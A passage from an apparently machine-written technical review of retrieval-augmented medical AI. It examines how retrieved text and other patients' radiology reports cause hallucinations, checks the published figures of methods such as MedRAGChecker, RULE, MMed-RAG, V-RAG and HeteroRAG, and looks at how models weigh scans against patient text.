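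Searching with a draft answer may also favour passages that agree with the draft, even when the draft is wrong. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Newer tests

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and stronger models may use evidence better. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, though also with older models. It covered five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, ten question sets, four search methods and four collections. The paper reports that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, far below the gains of up to 18% that Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 on MIRAGE, a text-only set of medical questions unrelated to the mirage effect. Some changes were larger. Mistral-7B's average score on three multiple-choice sets fell from 75.7% without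 retrieval to between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection.

To find out whether poor search was to blame, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which, according to a judge model, every search method had found enough evidence. With documents from one of the search methods, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 41% without documents to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the two models scored 26% and 25%, worse than with no documents. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness directly.

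Results with more recent systems are mixed too. In *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026), a system that searches eye-care guidelines scored 0.66 for accuracy on difficult questions, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.4. But it scored only 0.05 for completeness, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and the total scores were nearly equal. In *PetQA* (2026), a veterinary benchmark, retrieval improved factuality for 12 of 18 models on text questions and for 8 of 11 on questions with images. Retrieval can help, but designers have to test whether it does for each model and kind of question.

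### When the text supports a claim that is wrong for the patient

Some errors that Kim and colleagues describe came from following the retrieved text. One question mentioned a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL, which GPT-4o judged normal without retrieval. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not fit the context of the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1 described her. Both answers could pass an entailment check against those passages.

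In other cases the model goes beyond a sound passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) distinguishes claims that overstate a source from claims that the source does not mention. An overstated claim may apply a finding about one group of patients to everyone, or present an association as a cause. A careful entailment check should catch overstated claims, because the text does not support the stronger version. The check can't catch a claim that repeats its source accurately when the source is outdated or describes a different kind of patient.

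### How MedRAGChecker works

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) try to catch such claims with *MedRAGChecker*, a tool that adds a knowledge graph as a second source of evidence. A knowledge graph is a database that links related concepts, such as a drug and the conditions it can cause. The tool checks an answer in four steps.

1. **Claim extraction.** A language model splits the answer into short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – stomach bleeding". GPT-4.1 produced the training examples, and smaller models learned to imitate it.
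2. **Entailment check.** Three small medical models compare each claim with the retrieved passages. Their combined output includes *p*, the probability that the passages support the claim.
3. **Graph score.** The tool looks for the claim's subject and object in the graph and computes a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how plausible the connection is. With the graph BioPortal, a direct relation such as a listed use of a drug scores 0.9, and a looser connection through shared categories scores 0.2 to 0.7.
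4. **Combination.** If *p* is above 0.7 and *s* is below 0.3, the tool combines them. Otherwise it uses *p* alone, as it also does when it can't find the concepts in the graph.

The combined score *P* comes from

logit(*P*) = *β* × logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) × logit(*s*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

and *β* is the weight of the text. The graph can therefore only lower the score of a claim that the text check was ready to accept. This limits the damage from weak matches in the graph, which had led an earlier version to reject harmless advice about lifestyle.

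The main example is the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in these children, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain. The retrieved passages don't mention this risk, and the entailment check gives *p* = 0.93. The graph connects aspirin with Reye's syndrome, so *s* is 0.05. Ji and colleagues report a combined score of 0.18, so the claim is correctly rejected.

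That result depends on *β*, the weight given to the text. The recommended settings are *β* = 0.7 for new users and a passing score of 0.5. These give 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × (−2.94) = 0.93, which corresponds to *P* = 0.72, so the dangerous claim passes. To get 0.18, *β* would have to be about 0.26, which would give the graph almost three times as much weight as the text. The recommended settings give the text too much weight for the graph to correct the error in the example.

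The example also mixes two problems, a faulty entailment check and a wrong source. If the passages do not mention Reye's syndrome, they do not support the claim that aspirin is safe, and a better entailment check would have labelled it unsupported. In a second version of the example, the passage includes the words "avoid aspirin", so the check was wrong there too. The graph is needed only when the passage itself is wrong. For example, if the search returned an old textbook that recommends aspirin for children with a fever, the claim would be faithful to the retrieved text but still dangerous.

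### Does the graph help?

A knowledge graph can contradict a claim only if it contains the concepts that the claim relates. Ji and colleagues compared BioPortal, which covered 94.2% of the pairs of concepts in the claims, with DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, which covered 62.7%. They define the hallucination rate as the share of claims that the checker labelled contradicted, whereas MM-RAGChecker uses the term for the share of unsupported claims. The rate averaged 29.2% with text alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point gap between the graphs to coverage.

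The results for individual models tell a different story. The last column adds the rule that limits when the graph may intervene.

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | DRKG | BioPortal without the rule | BioPortal with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
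| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

The published averages for text and DRKG can be reproduced only by including a fourth model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, which the paper says it left out of the main comparison because its answers yielded too few usable claims. Without that model, DRKG raises the rate by about one point rather than five. When neither graph has the rule, BioPortal and DRKG differ by 0.7 points, or by 3.7 points if GPT-4.1 replaces the small models as the checker. Most of BioPortal's advantage in the table therefore comes from the rule rather than from the graph's coverage.

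Wrong matches may be a bigger problem than missing concepts, because a claim the tool can't find in the graph keeps its text score. People who checked a sample of claims matched to DRKG found that the tool had identified the right subject 78% of the time and the right object 76%.

Ji and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge 86 claims on which the text check and the combined check gave different verdicts. The reported agreement with the annotators was 63.4% for the text check and 69.8% for the combined check. These figures can't both be right for such claims, because a human label can match at most one of two different verdicts, so the percentages can't add up to more than 100%.

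A more basic problem with the test is that annotators had to judge each claim by the retrieved passages alone. If a passage recommended aspirin for a feverish child, the correct label for a claim repeating that advice would be "supported", and if the graph flagged it, that would count as a mistake. The test can show that the graph helps correct misreadings of the text, but not that it catches medically false claims that the text supports. To test that, clinicians would have to label each claim twice, once for whether the passages support it and once for whether it is true.

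### How far do judges agree?

The small checking models learned from GPT-4.1's labels. To test how much would change with another teacher model, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same claims against the same passages. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement, corrected for chance.

| Question set | Where the questions come from | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 96.2% | 0.84 |
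| MedQuAD | US government health websites | 91.9% | 0.74 |
| LiveQA | Messages from the public to a medical library | 68.9% | 0.53 |
| MedRedQA | A Reddit forum where doctors answer | 32.1% | 0.13 |

Agreement between the judges was high for research questions but close to zero for the long, informal questions that people post about their own health. The score can therefore depend largely on which judge is used. For Med-Qwen2-7B's answers to the Reddit questions, GPT-4.1 labelled 31.4% of the claims supported and 48.0% contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled 12.7% supported and 5.6% contradicted. This gap is too large for either judge's figures to be a usable estimate of the model's faithfulness.

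Newer judges can do much better on a narrower task. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 and physicians agreed on 91.3% of 300 cited claims, with a kappa of 0.82. They differed mostly on claims that needed one step of medical inference. For example, a source advises against a drug if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the model's answer states that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading is defensible, because a drug advised against below 30 might still need a lower dose at 50, and the quoted sentence doesn't rule that out at 72 either. Benchmark designers have to decide in advance how much medical knowledge a judge may add.

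Few studies in this field report how well their raters agreed. Of the 94 studies in the review that used human raters, only 26 did so, and of the 41 that used judge models, 15 described any safeguard against bias. Kim et al. and Ji et al. are more open than most, which is partly why the weaknesses in their results are visible.

### Errors that doctors find and checkers miss

Most of these comparisons give the checker and the human the same passages. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested a harder and more realistic case, where the checker has to find its own evidence. They used answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the false statements. A program split the answers into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30 million. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supported,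 refuted, without evidence, or ambiguous if the passages conflicted.

On a subset that clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the errors they had found. Counting the labels "without evidence" and "ambiguous" as alarms raised this share to 55.8%, but then more than half of the alarms were false. GPT-5.4 found the same share of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, although it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Replacing the collection with a Google search lowered the share to 17.4%.

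One difficulty is that published evidence rarely matches a claim exactly. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an answer gives a dose of ibuprofen in milligrams, but the passage gives it per kilogram of body weight. Another claim, that elderly patients need a lower dose, may require one passage linking age to liver function and a second linking liver function to dose. A judge model rated only 14.5% of the passages from the best search program as good on all five of the study's criteria, which include matching the right patients. For MedCPT, the program that Kim and colleagues used, the figure was 2%.

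The older and smaller Mistral Small 3 had the highest detection rate, 34.9%. But the judge model rated every step of the written reasoning correct in only 64% of Mistral's cases, compared with 89% of GPT-5.4's. Mistral often overlooked or misinterpreted passages, so some of its extra detections were probably luck.

These misses matter because citations influence doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions with a retrieval system and rated how well its sources supported its answers. They resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when they thought the sources did not support them, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought the sources did. Some may have rated the sources more generously because they already believed the answer, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, a check against the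 retrieved text is least likely to stop a wrong answer when its citation is convincing.

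## What happens when a medical model retrieves the reports of similar patients?

In the effusion case, the false PICC line came from the report of another patient with a similar X-ray. Experiments show that such reports can raise both a model's accuracy scores and its number of false findings.

### From the scan to the prompt

Most of these systems search with the patient's scan. An encoder converts the scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search program picks the stored studies with the closest embeddings. Each study contains the images and report from one examination. The system then adds the reports from those studies to the prompt, which also contains the scan and the question.

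What counts as close depends on how developers trained the encoder. The usual method, contrastive learning, gives the encoder batches of scans with their reports and trains it to match each scan to its own report. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between scan *i* and report *j*, the training minimises

loss for scan *i* = −ln(exp(*S*ᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*S*ᵢⱼ))

The loss is small when a scan is much closer to its own report than to the other reports in the batch. For a healthy patient's scan, another healthy patient's report counts as a wrong match, so the training does not directly push healthy patients' scans together.

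### A test on 100 chest X-rays

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured how retrieved reports affect a model's answers. They took 500 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with reports, and used 400 as the search pool and 100 for testing, with no patient in both groups. The encoder BioMedCLIP found the three nearest reports for each test X-ray. LLaVA-1.5, a small general-purpose model from 2023, then wrote a report in three conditions: with no retrieved reports, with the three nearest, and with three deliberately mismatched reports that shared no findings with the patient.

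To compare the reports, they used CheXbert, a program that reads a radiology report and fills in 14 labels, such as edema, pleural effusion and "no finding". Each label can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned) (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024, *LaB-RAG*). Idoko and colleagues counted a finding as present only if its label was positive. They ran CheXbert on the generated, retrieved and reference reports alike because an earlier program had recorded "pulmonary edema" in the model's reports but "edema" in the radiologists' reports, so every correct mention of edema counted as a hallucination.

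A retrieval-induced hallucination is a finding that appears in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the patient's reference report. The table shows the share of generated reports that contain at least one such hallucination. It also shows clinical F1, which measures how well the findings in the generated reports match those in the reference reports.

| Reports in the prompt | Clinical F1 | Any unsupported finding | Retrieval-induced hallucination |
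|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 32% | 0% |
| Three nearest | 0.40 | 80% | 76% |
| Three mismatched | 0.04 | 98% | 98% |

Giving the model the nearest reports doubled its clinical F1 but led to many more false findings. Without them, the model missed most of what the radiologists had reported. The nearest reports shared at least one finding with the patient in 55 of the 100 studies, so a model that copies from them will recover some real findings along with the false ones.

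Copying alone could account for nearly all of the improvement. On average, 27% of the findings in the retrieved reports were right for the patient, and the reports covered 60% of the findings of patients who had any. A program that ignored the X-ray and listed every finding in the three reports would therefore have an F1 of about 2 × 0.27 × 0.60 ÷ (0.27 + 0.60) = 0.37. This is close to the model's 0.40, though the comparison is rough because the two averages cover different groups of patients.

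### How much overlap is chance?

The 0% in the first row is true by definition because there were no retrieved reports to match. To estimate how often a false finding would match by chance, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model wrote without retrieval with the retrieved reports it would have received. In 18% of studies, the model's report contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in the retrieved reports. The observed rates of 76% and 98% are four to five times as high.

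That control probably underestimates how often findings match by chance, because the reports written without retrieval contained fewer false findings that could match. Only 32 had any, and 18 of those matched (56%). With the nearest reports, 80 had at least one false finding, and 76 of those matched (95%). If those 80 had matched at the 56% rate, the overlap would have been about 45%, well above 18% but far below 76%. The rise from 32 to 80 reports with false findings is stronger evidence of harm, because it compares the same X-rays and doesn't depend on how many matches are due to chance.

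CheXbert's labels add some uncertainty too. A radiologist may leave a minor finding out of a report, so the image could support a finding that counts as false. If the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", the reference counts as having no pneumonia, so a generated report that states pneumonia outright counts as containing a hallucination.

### Phrases from other patients' reports

The model also copied wording. When it was given the nearest reports, 95% of its answers contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own. None of its answers without retrieval did. The longest copied run in each answer had a median length of 17 words, and one was 70 words long.

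An exact match proves that text was copied but not that it is wrong, since "the lungs are clear" may be true of both patients. However, Idoko and colleagues give examples that are specific to one patient, including "right breast is absent" and "right sided PICC line tip is in the cavoatrial junction". The second is almost exactly the error in the effusion case. CheXbert would reduce it to a positive label for support devices, so if the patient had a pacemaker, the labels would agree and the false PICC line would go unnoticed.

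### Why normal X-rays retrieve abnormal reports

Of the 100 test X-rays, 28 were labeled normal. For 24 of these, at least one of the three nearest reports described disease. Idoko and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity depends mostly on anatomy and how the X-ray was taken, and much less on whether the patient is ill. In one of their examples, the model correctly reported no disease from the X-ray alone, but reported a lung lesion when it also received the nearest reports.

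The make-up of the pool is another possible explanation. If 28% of the stored reports were normal, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only 0.28³ = 2% of the time. The search returned three normal reports for 4 of the 28 normal X-rays, or 14%. This was better than chance, but not by enough to overcome a pool made up mostly of sick patients. Idoko and colleagues recommend paying attention to the balance of normal studies in a collection, and warn that a clinic with only a few hundred past reports would be in much the same position as their experiment.

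### Similarity as a warning sign

In this experiment, using a retrieved report only if its scan was similar enough to the patient's would not have been an effective safeguard. The top match had an average similarity of 0.944 in studies with a retrieval-induced hallucination and 0.941 in those without. When Idoko and colleagues split the studies into four groups of 25, from least to most similar, the hallucination rates were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Groups this small could hide a weak relationship between similarity and hallucination, but a safety threshold would need a strong relationship to be useful.

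The scores were also bunched together, between 0.860 and 0.979, so nearly every stored X-ray looked like a good match. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that declines to write a report if the best match scores below a threshold. The average top score was 0.980, and the system declined none of the chest X-rays in its evaluation, though it did reject a photograph that wasn't a chest X-ray. A threshold like this can filter out the wrong kind of image without showing whether a matching patient has the same disease.

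### Filtering by disease

Idoko and colleagues then simulated a filter based on disease labels. It compares the findings in a retrieved report with the patient's, using

*J* = findings that both have ÷ findings that at least one of them has

and keeps the report if *J* is high enough. The table shows averages for each patient.

| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings in them | Patient's findings covered | Normal patients with no abnormal report |
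|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| *J* at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| *J* at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| Report has no findings that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

The filter at 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any useful ones. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a filter that selects for agreement with the patient will always reduce disagreement. The unchanged coverage is more informative, because it shows that the unsupported and useful findings were mostly in different reports.

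In the effusion case, the filter would still let through the report with the PICC line. The patient has one label (effusion) and the other patient's report has two (effusion and support devices), so *J* is 1/2 and the report passes at either threshold. Only the strictest rule would reject it, and that rule loses more than half of the useful findings.

These are best-case results, because the simulation used the patient's true labels, which come from the radiologist's report, while a real system has to predict them from the image. When Idoko and colleagues instead used the findings in LLaVA-1.5's own image-only reports, coverage fell to 16%. They also didn't generate new reports from the filtered evidence, so they have not shown that the filter reduces hallucinations.

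Song and colleagues had already built a working filter of this kind. Small classifiers predict CheXbert labels from the X-ray's embedding, and the system keeps only stored reports whose positive labels match the prediction exactly. A text-only model then writes the new report from the top five, without the X-ray. The system outscored other retrieval systems on clinical measures. One of those measures, F1 on the CheXbert labels, uses the same labels as the filter, so a high score can't rule out copied details that the labels don't capture. *MARCH* (2026) describes a similar method for CT scans, which retrieves reports with a similar pattern across 18 predicted abnormalities.

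Idoko and colleagues describe their study as a pilot. A larger pool would probably contain better matches, a specialised radiology model might use them differently, and only a manual review can determine whether a particular finding was copied. The 100 test studies also came from 27 patients, so they provide less evidence than studies from 100 different patients would. The pilot gives good reason to test for this failure in current systems, but the 76% is not a reliable estimate of how often they fail.

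### RULE: how many reports, and when to ignore them

Earlier researchers had tried to make models less dependent on the retrieved reports. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had written from radiology and eye-clinic reports, such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" When the model received retrieved reports, between 47% and 59% of its wrong answers were to questions it had answered correctly without the reports.

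The first part of RULE chooses how many reports to retrieve. For each candidate number *k*, it measures the error rate *r* on *n* validation questions, then tests whether the true error rate could exceed a limit *α*. When *r* is below *α*, one of its two bounds on the probability of seeing so few errors by luck is

*p* = exp(−*n* × [*r* ln(*r*/*α*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *α*))])

The second bound comes from the binomial distribution, and RULE uses the smaller of the two. It accepts *k* if *p* is at most *δ* divided by the number of candidates, where *δ* is the risk of a mistake the designers will tolerate.

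Suppose the limit is 25%, the model gets 20% of the validation questions wrong, and there are five candidate values of *k* with *δ* = 0.1, so *p* must be at most 0.02. With 1,000 questions, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.0009, and RULE accepts *k*. With 100 questions, it gives about 0.5, and RULE rejects *k* (the second bound doesn't change this). The guarantee covers the average error rate on questions like the validation ones, so it doesn't protect an individual patient whose nearest reports happen to be misleading.

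The second part retrains the model on questions it answered correctly without retrieval but wrongly with it. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Here is the accuracy at each stage.

| Version | IU-Xray (chest) | Harvard-FairVLMed (eye) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
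| Ordinary retrieval | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Calibrated number of reports | 78.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% |
| Retraining, ordinary retrieval | 84.1% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| Both | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.9% |

On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by more than eight points, and choosing a better number of reports only restored it to about its original level. Most of the later gain came from retraining the model. But Xia and colleagues did not test the retrained model without retrieval, so some of that gain may simply reflect extra training on this kind of question.

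The baseline was also easy to beat. Without retrieval or retraining, the original model reached 81.6% on MIMIC-CXR when it used beam search, a standard method that compares several possible continuations before choosing one. RULE scored 2.3 points higher. On the eye images, the published accuracy, precision and recall of several comparison methods imply that "yes" is correct for about 86% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would come within about a point of RULE.

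### MMed-RAG: separate searches and swapped images

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *MMed-RAG*. A classifier decides whether an image is from radiology, ophthalmology or pathology, then sends it to an encoder trained for that field. The system ranks the reports by similarity score and cuts off the list where the score drops sharply. If *S*ᵢ is the score of the *i*-th report, the list ends at the first *i* for which ln(*S*ᵢ ÷ *S*ᵢ₊₁) exceeds a fixed threshold.

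This cut-off relies on similarity, which did not predict harm in the experiment by Idoko and colleagues. Both results can be right, because MMed-RAG's cut-off depends on a drop in similarity within one list, and its encoders were trained differently. The cut-off added 2 to 3 points to the average of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, while the retraining that followed added 6 to 11.

The retraining includes examples in which the model answered correctly even though researchers had replaced the patient's image with a noisy, unrelated one. Such an answer must have come from the retrieved reports, so the training treats it as one to avoid. When the model saw only the replacement image and did not give the original image's answer, adding the reports retrieved for the original image switched it to that answer 55% of the time before retraining and 28% afterwards. These were yes-or-no questions, so any change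 of answer would count, and a model that answered at random would score 50%. The fall to 28% shows that the reports changed fewer answers, but the original 55% is weak evidence that the model was following their content.

MMed-RAG also reduced what Xia and colleagues call over-reliance from 43% to 8%. They define over-reliance in one place as the share of originally correct answers that retrieval made wrong, and in another as the share of errors that retrieval caused. These shares can differ widely, so it is hard to know how many patients the improvement would affect.

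MMed-RAG and RULE were within two points of each other in accuracy on the chest and eye images. MMed-RAG was more accurate on two sets of pathology images, with 73.0% against 69.0% on one and 64.5% against 61.4% on the other. Accuracy makes the improvement on the eye images look much larger than it is, but AUROC (where 50% is guessing) also rose, from 63% for the original model to 77% with RULE and 81% with MMed-RAG.

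### Adding the retrieved images

RULE and MMed-RAG give the model other patients' reports but not their scans, so the model can't compare the images. V-RAG, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supplies both. It retrieves five similar images with their reports, and the model then answers whether the patient has a particular condition. These are the results for RadFM, a medical model that can take several images, on 9,411 questions from MIMIC-CXR.

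| What the model received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's image only | 0.921 | 0.206 | 0.381 |
| Plus reports | 0.760 | 0.943 | 0.711 |
| Plus reports and images (V-RAG) | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.721 |
| V-RAG with extra training | 0.790 | 0.921 | 0.751 |

Adding the retrieved images to the reports raised F1 by only one point. Most of the gain over the original model came from answering "yes" more often. Taken at face value, the precision and recall imply about five times as many "yes" answers with V-RAG as without retrieval, and about 15 times as many false ones. (The published F1 scores don't follow from the precision and recall beside them, so the paper must average them in some other way.)

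The model still had an F1 of 0.705 when it was given the five similar images without their reports, which supports this reading. Unlabelled scans of other people provide little information about whether this patient has pneumonia, so the longer prompt may have made the model more likely to say "yes". These figures show fewer missed conditions but more invented ones, although Chu and colleagues call the method a way to reduce hallucinations.

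A text-only model also corrected full reports by rewriting them to agree with V-RAG's answers. The reports were scored with RadGraph F1, which measures how well medical terms and the relations between them match those in the radiologists' reports. The corrections raised the strictest version of this score from 0.102 to 0.118, but most of the content still didn't match.

### How well does medical search work?

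All these methods depend on finding useful reports. *M3Retrieve*, by Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), tests search programs on about 165,000 queries and 1.2 million documents and images from 16 medical fields. Its score, NDCG@10, is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of the first ten results. If a query has only one relevant item, the score is 100 when that item ranks first, 50 when it ranks third and 0 when it ranks below tenth.

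| Task | Best program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the summary of a patient's question | NV-Embed (text only) | 89.7 |
| Find the passage that goes with an image and caption | MM-Embed (text and images) | 45.5 |
| Find another image from the same case | MedImageInsight (text and images) | 43.5 |
| Find the matching case report | BM25 (keywords only) | 11.5 |

The last task is the closest to retrieving similar patients, and the best program on it was a decades-old method that counts matching words and ignores the image. Five of the six programs that use images scored below 2. However, the report of the same case gets the top relevance grade, and a similar case gets half as many points. A program that finds a different patient with the same disease could therefore be quite useful to a doctor and still score poorly.

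The choice of search query also matters. In the experiment by Samanta, when the query was the image alone, the top five results included a patient with a shared diagnosis for 63% of X-rays. Combining the image with the patient's own report raised this to over 95%, but a system that drafts reports wouldn't have that report yet. Adding the question to the image search is more realistic. In *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations*, Jimenez-Pano, Escalante and Hernández-Farías (2026) tested an unmodified LLaVA-Med-1.5 with reports from different searches. On MIMIC-CXR, its accuracy was 75.8% without retrieval, 73.3% with reports found by image, 81.9% with reports found by question, and 82.6% with a combination of the two. On IU-Xray, though, searching by image was best, at 86.8%, and the combination scored only 76.1%.

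### HeteroRAG: reports and documents together

In *HeteroRAG*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) improved the search and added sources that aren't about individual patients. They trained separate encoders on 1.1 million image-report pairs from radiology, 0.11 million from ophthalmology and 1.5 million from pathology. Their radiology encoder ranked an image's own report among the top five 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the encoder from RULE and MMed-RAG. This shows that the encoder can match an image to its own report, but in use the patient's own report isn't in the collection. The test doesn't measure whether the next-best reports describe patients with the same disease.

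A second model writes separate search queries for research papers, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and a knowledge graph. The answering model is then retrained with MMed-RAG's method, extended to cover documents as well as reports. Its accuracy on three sets of questions shows what each source added.

| Version of Lingshu-7B | Radiology | Ophthalmology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 80.8% | 49.3% |
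| Trained on the questions, no retrieval | 78.0% | 87.2% | 62.4% |
| HeteroRAG without reports | 79.2% | 88.9% | 59.8% |
| HeteroRAG without documents | 78.3% | 86.2% | 57.4% |
| Full HeteroRAG | 82.1% | 91.3% | 70.0% |

The second row, ordinary training on the questions, is the control that RULE lacked. It accounts for between 43% and 63% of the total gain, and on pathology it did better than HeteroRAG with either source removed. The full system still clearly beats it, by four to eight points. Smaller differences are less reliable. On radiology questions, for example, removing only the guidelines lowered accuracy to 77.0%, below the accuracy with all the documents removed.

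Chen and colleagues also retested the older methods with Lingshu-7B, a stronger model than LLaVA-Med-1.5. RULE gained 1.3 points on the same radiology questions and lost half a point on SLAKE, another question set, so its large gains in 2024 did not carry over to the stronger model.

In principle, HeteroRAG has the sources needed in the effusion case, with guidelines for advice and the scan for findings. But its accuracy scores don't show whether a claim about the patient came from the scan or from another patient's report.

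### Retrieving pages as images

Retrieval can be multimodal even when there is no scan. Medical papers put much of their information in tables and diagrams, which software often garbles when converting a page to plain text. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes MedVRAG, a system that searches about 350,000 pages of medical articles stored as images. A language model narrows the results using short summaries of the pages. Qwen2.5-VL-32B then reads the ten best pages and either answers or writes a new query. The process runs for up to three rounds, and the model keeps notes between them.

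Chen and colleagues tested it on four parts of the text-only MIRAGE question set. The table shows the average accuracy as they added each component.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 72.8% |
| Passages of extracted text | 75.1% |
| Page images instead | 76.1% |
| Up to three rounds of search | 77.6% |
| Notes kept between rounds (full system) | 78.6% |

Page images account for only one of the 5.8 points, and even that is uncertain. These results come from a single run, and the version with page images also received the written summaries that the text version lacked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also judged that 59 of 100 questions the full system got right and the text version got wrong depended on a table or figure. But the full system also searched repeatedly and kept notes, so the images may not be the reason it did better on those questions.

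The score counts only the chosen option (a letter, or yes, no or maybe), not the brief justification that the prompt asks for. The model was right 72.8% of the time without any pages, so many of the full system's correct answers probably didn't need them. A model can also pick the right option from memory while citing a page that doesn't support it, or misread a dosage table without changing its choice.

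Chen and colleagues checked for support on one part of the set, MedQA, where a judge model rated 85.3% of the correct answers as supported by the cited page. However, the judge was given only a short machine-written summary of the page, and it belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a measure of how well the page images support the answers.

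## Which does a medical model follow when the scan and the text conflict?

If a scan and a report agree, a correct answer could have come from either one. To find out which input a model relies on, researchers give it a scan and a text that disagree. Most of these experiments present the text as the patient's own record, so relying on it is more reasonable than relying on the similar patients' reports in the previous section.

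### Changing one input at a time

As in the earlier tests that swapped images, researchers replace one input, here the X-ray or the text about the patient, and keep everything else fixed. They usually count changes only among the answers that were right at first:

flip rate = correct answers that become wrong ÷ all answers that were correct at first

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, provided no patient text, kept a yes-or-no question fixed and changed only the X-ray. The small medical model MedGemma 1.5 changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but it also changed 23.9% when the label was the same. The difference of about 30 percentage points is a better measure of how much its answers depended on the finding than the 53.5% alone. MedGemma 1.5 therefore makes some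 use of X-rays when it has no text about the patient.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with text from the patient's record. Half of the X-rays were normal, and half had one of five conditions, such as edema or pleural effusion. The models had to decide whether each case was abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

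| Model | Original pair | Text replaced | X-ray replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 20% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 20% | 78% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% |

When the X-ray and the text conflicted, MedGemma followed the text 72% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so about 82% of the time. The study scores every answer against the original label, which is the text's label once the X-ray has changed. MedGemma's 72% accuracy on changed X-rays is therefore the share of answers that followed the text, and scoring by the new X-ray would have given it 28%. This scoring is why changing the text appears to lower accuracy far more than changing the image. The last two columns add up to almost exactly 100% because they measure the same preference twice.

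The published flip rates range from 31.3% for Janus-Pro to 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro when the text is changed, and from 2.0% to 15.5% when the X-ray is changed. The 66.0% figure must be too low if it is a share of the answers that were originally correct. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers flipped, or about 80%. The published rates look more like shares of all cases.

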